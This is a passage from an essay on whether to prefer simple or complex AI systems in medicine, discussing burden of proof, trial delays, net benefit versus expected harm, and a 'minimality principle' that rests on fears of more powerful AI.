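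This requirement is largely compatible with London's view, because a complex system that does better in a good trial has met the burden of proof. Networks that read medical images could often meet it easily, because no simple model performs nearly as well. But trials take time, and if the network in the example does find 15 more patients a year than the additive model, a two-year delay means missing 30 patients. Long trials are therefore easiest to justify where a hidden fault could do much more damage than the delay. The simple system needs testing too, because placing the burden of proof on the complex system doesn't show that the simple one is safe.

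Whether to always take the least capable system above a fixed standard depends on how benefit and harm change with capability:

net value = benefit − expected harm

The least capable system that meets the required standard is best when further capability adds expected harm but no benefit. Sorting a list of names is an example, because a more capable program can't improve on a correctly sorted list. In predicting which patients will deteriorate, however, further capability can add benefit by identifying more of those patients.

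The minimality principle depends on a much stronger assumption about harm, which is that a slightly more powerful AI makes the destruction of the world more likely. If that is true, almost no ordinary benefit could justify the extra power. People who doubt this assumption have no reason to apply the same rule to a hospital's risk model, but they may still have good reason not to use a general AI agent for that job. If the hospital only needs a risk estimate, the agent's ability to send messages and change records adds danger without improving the estimate.
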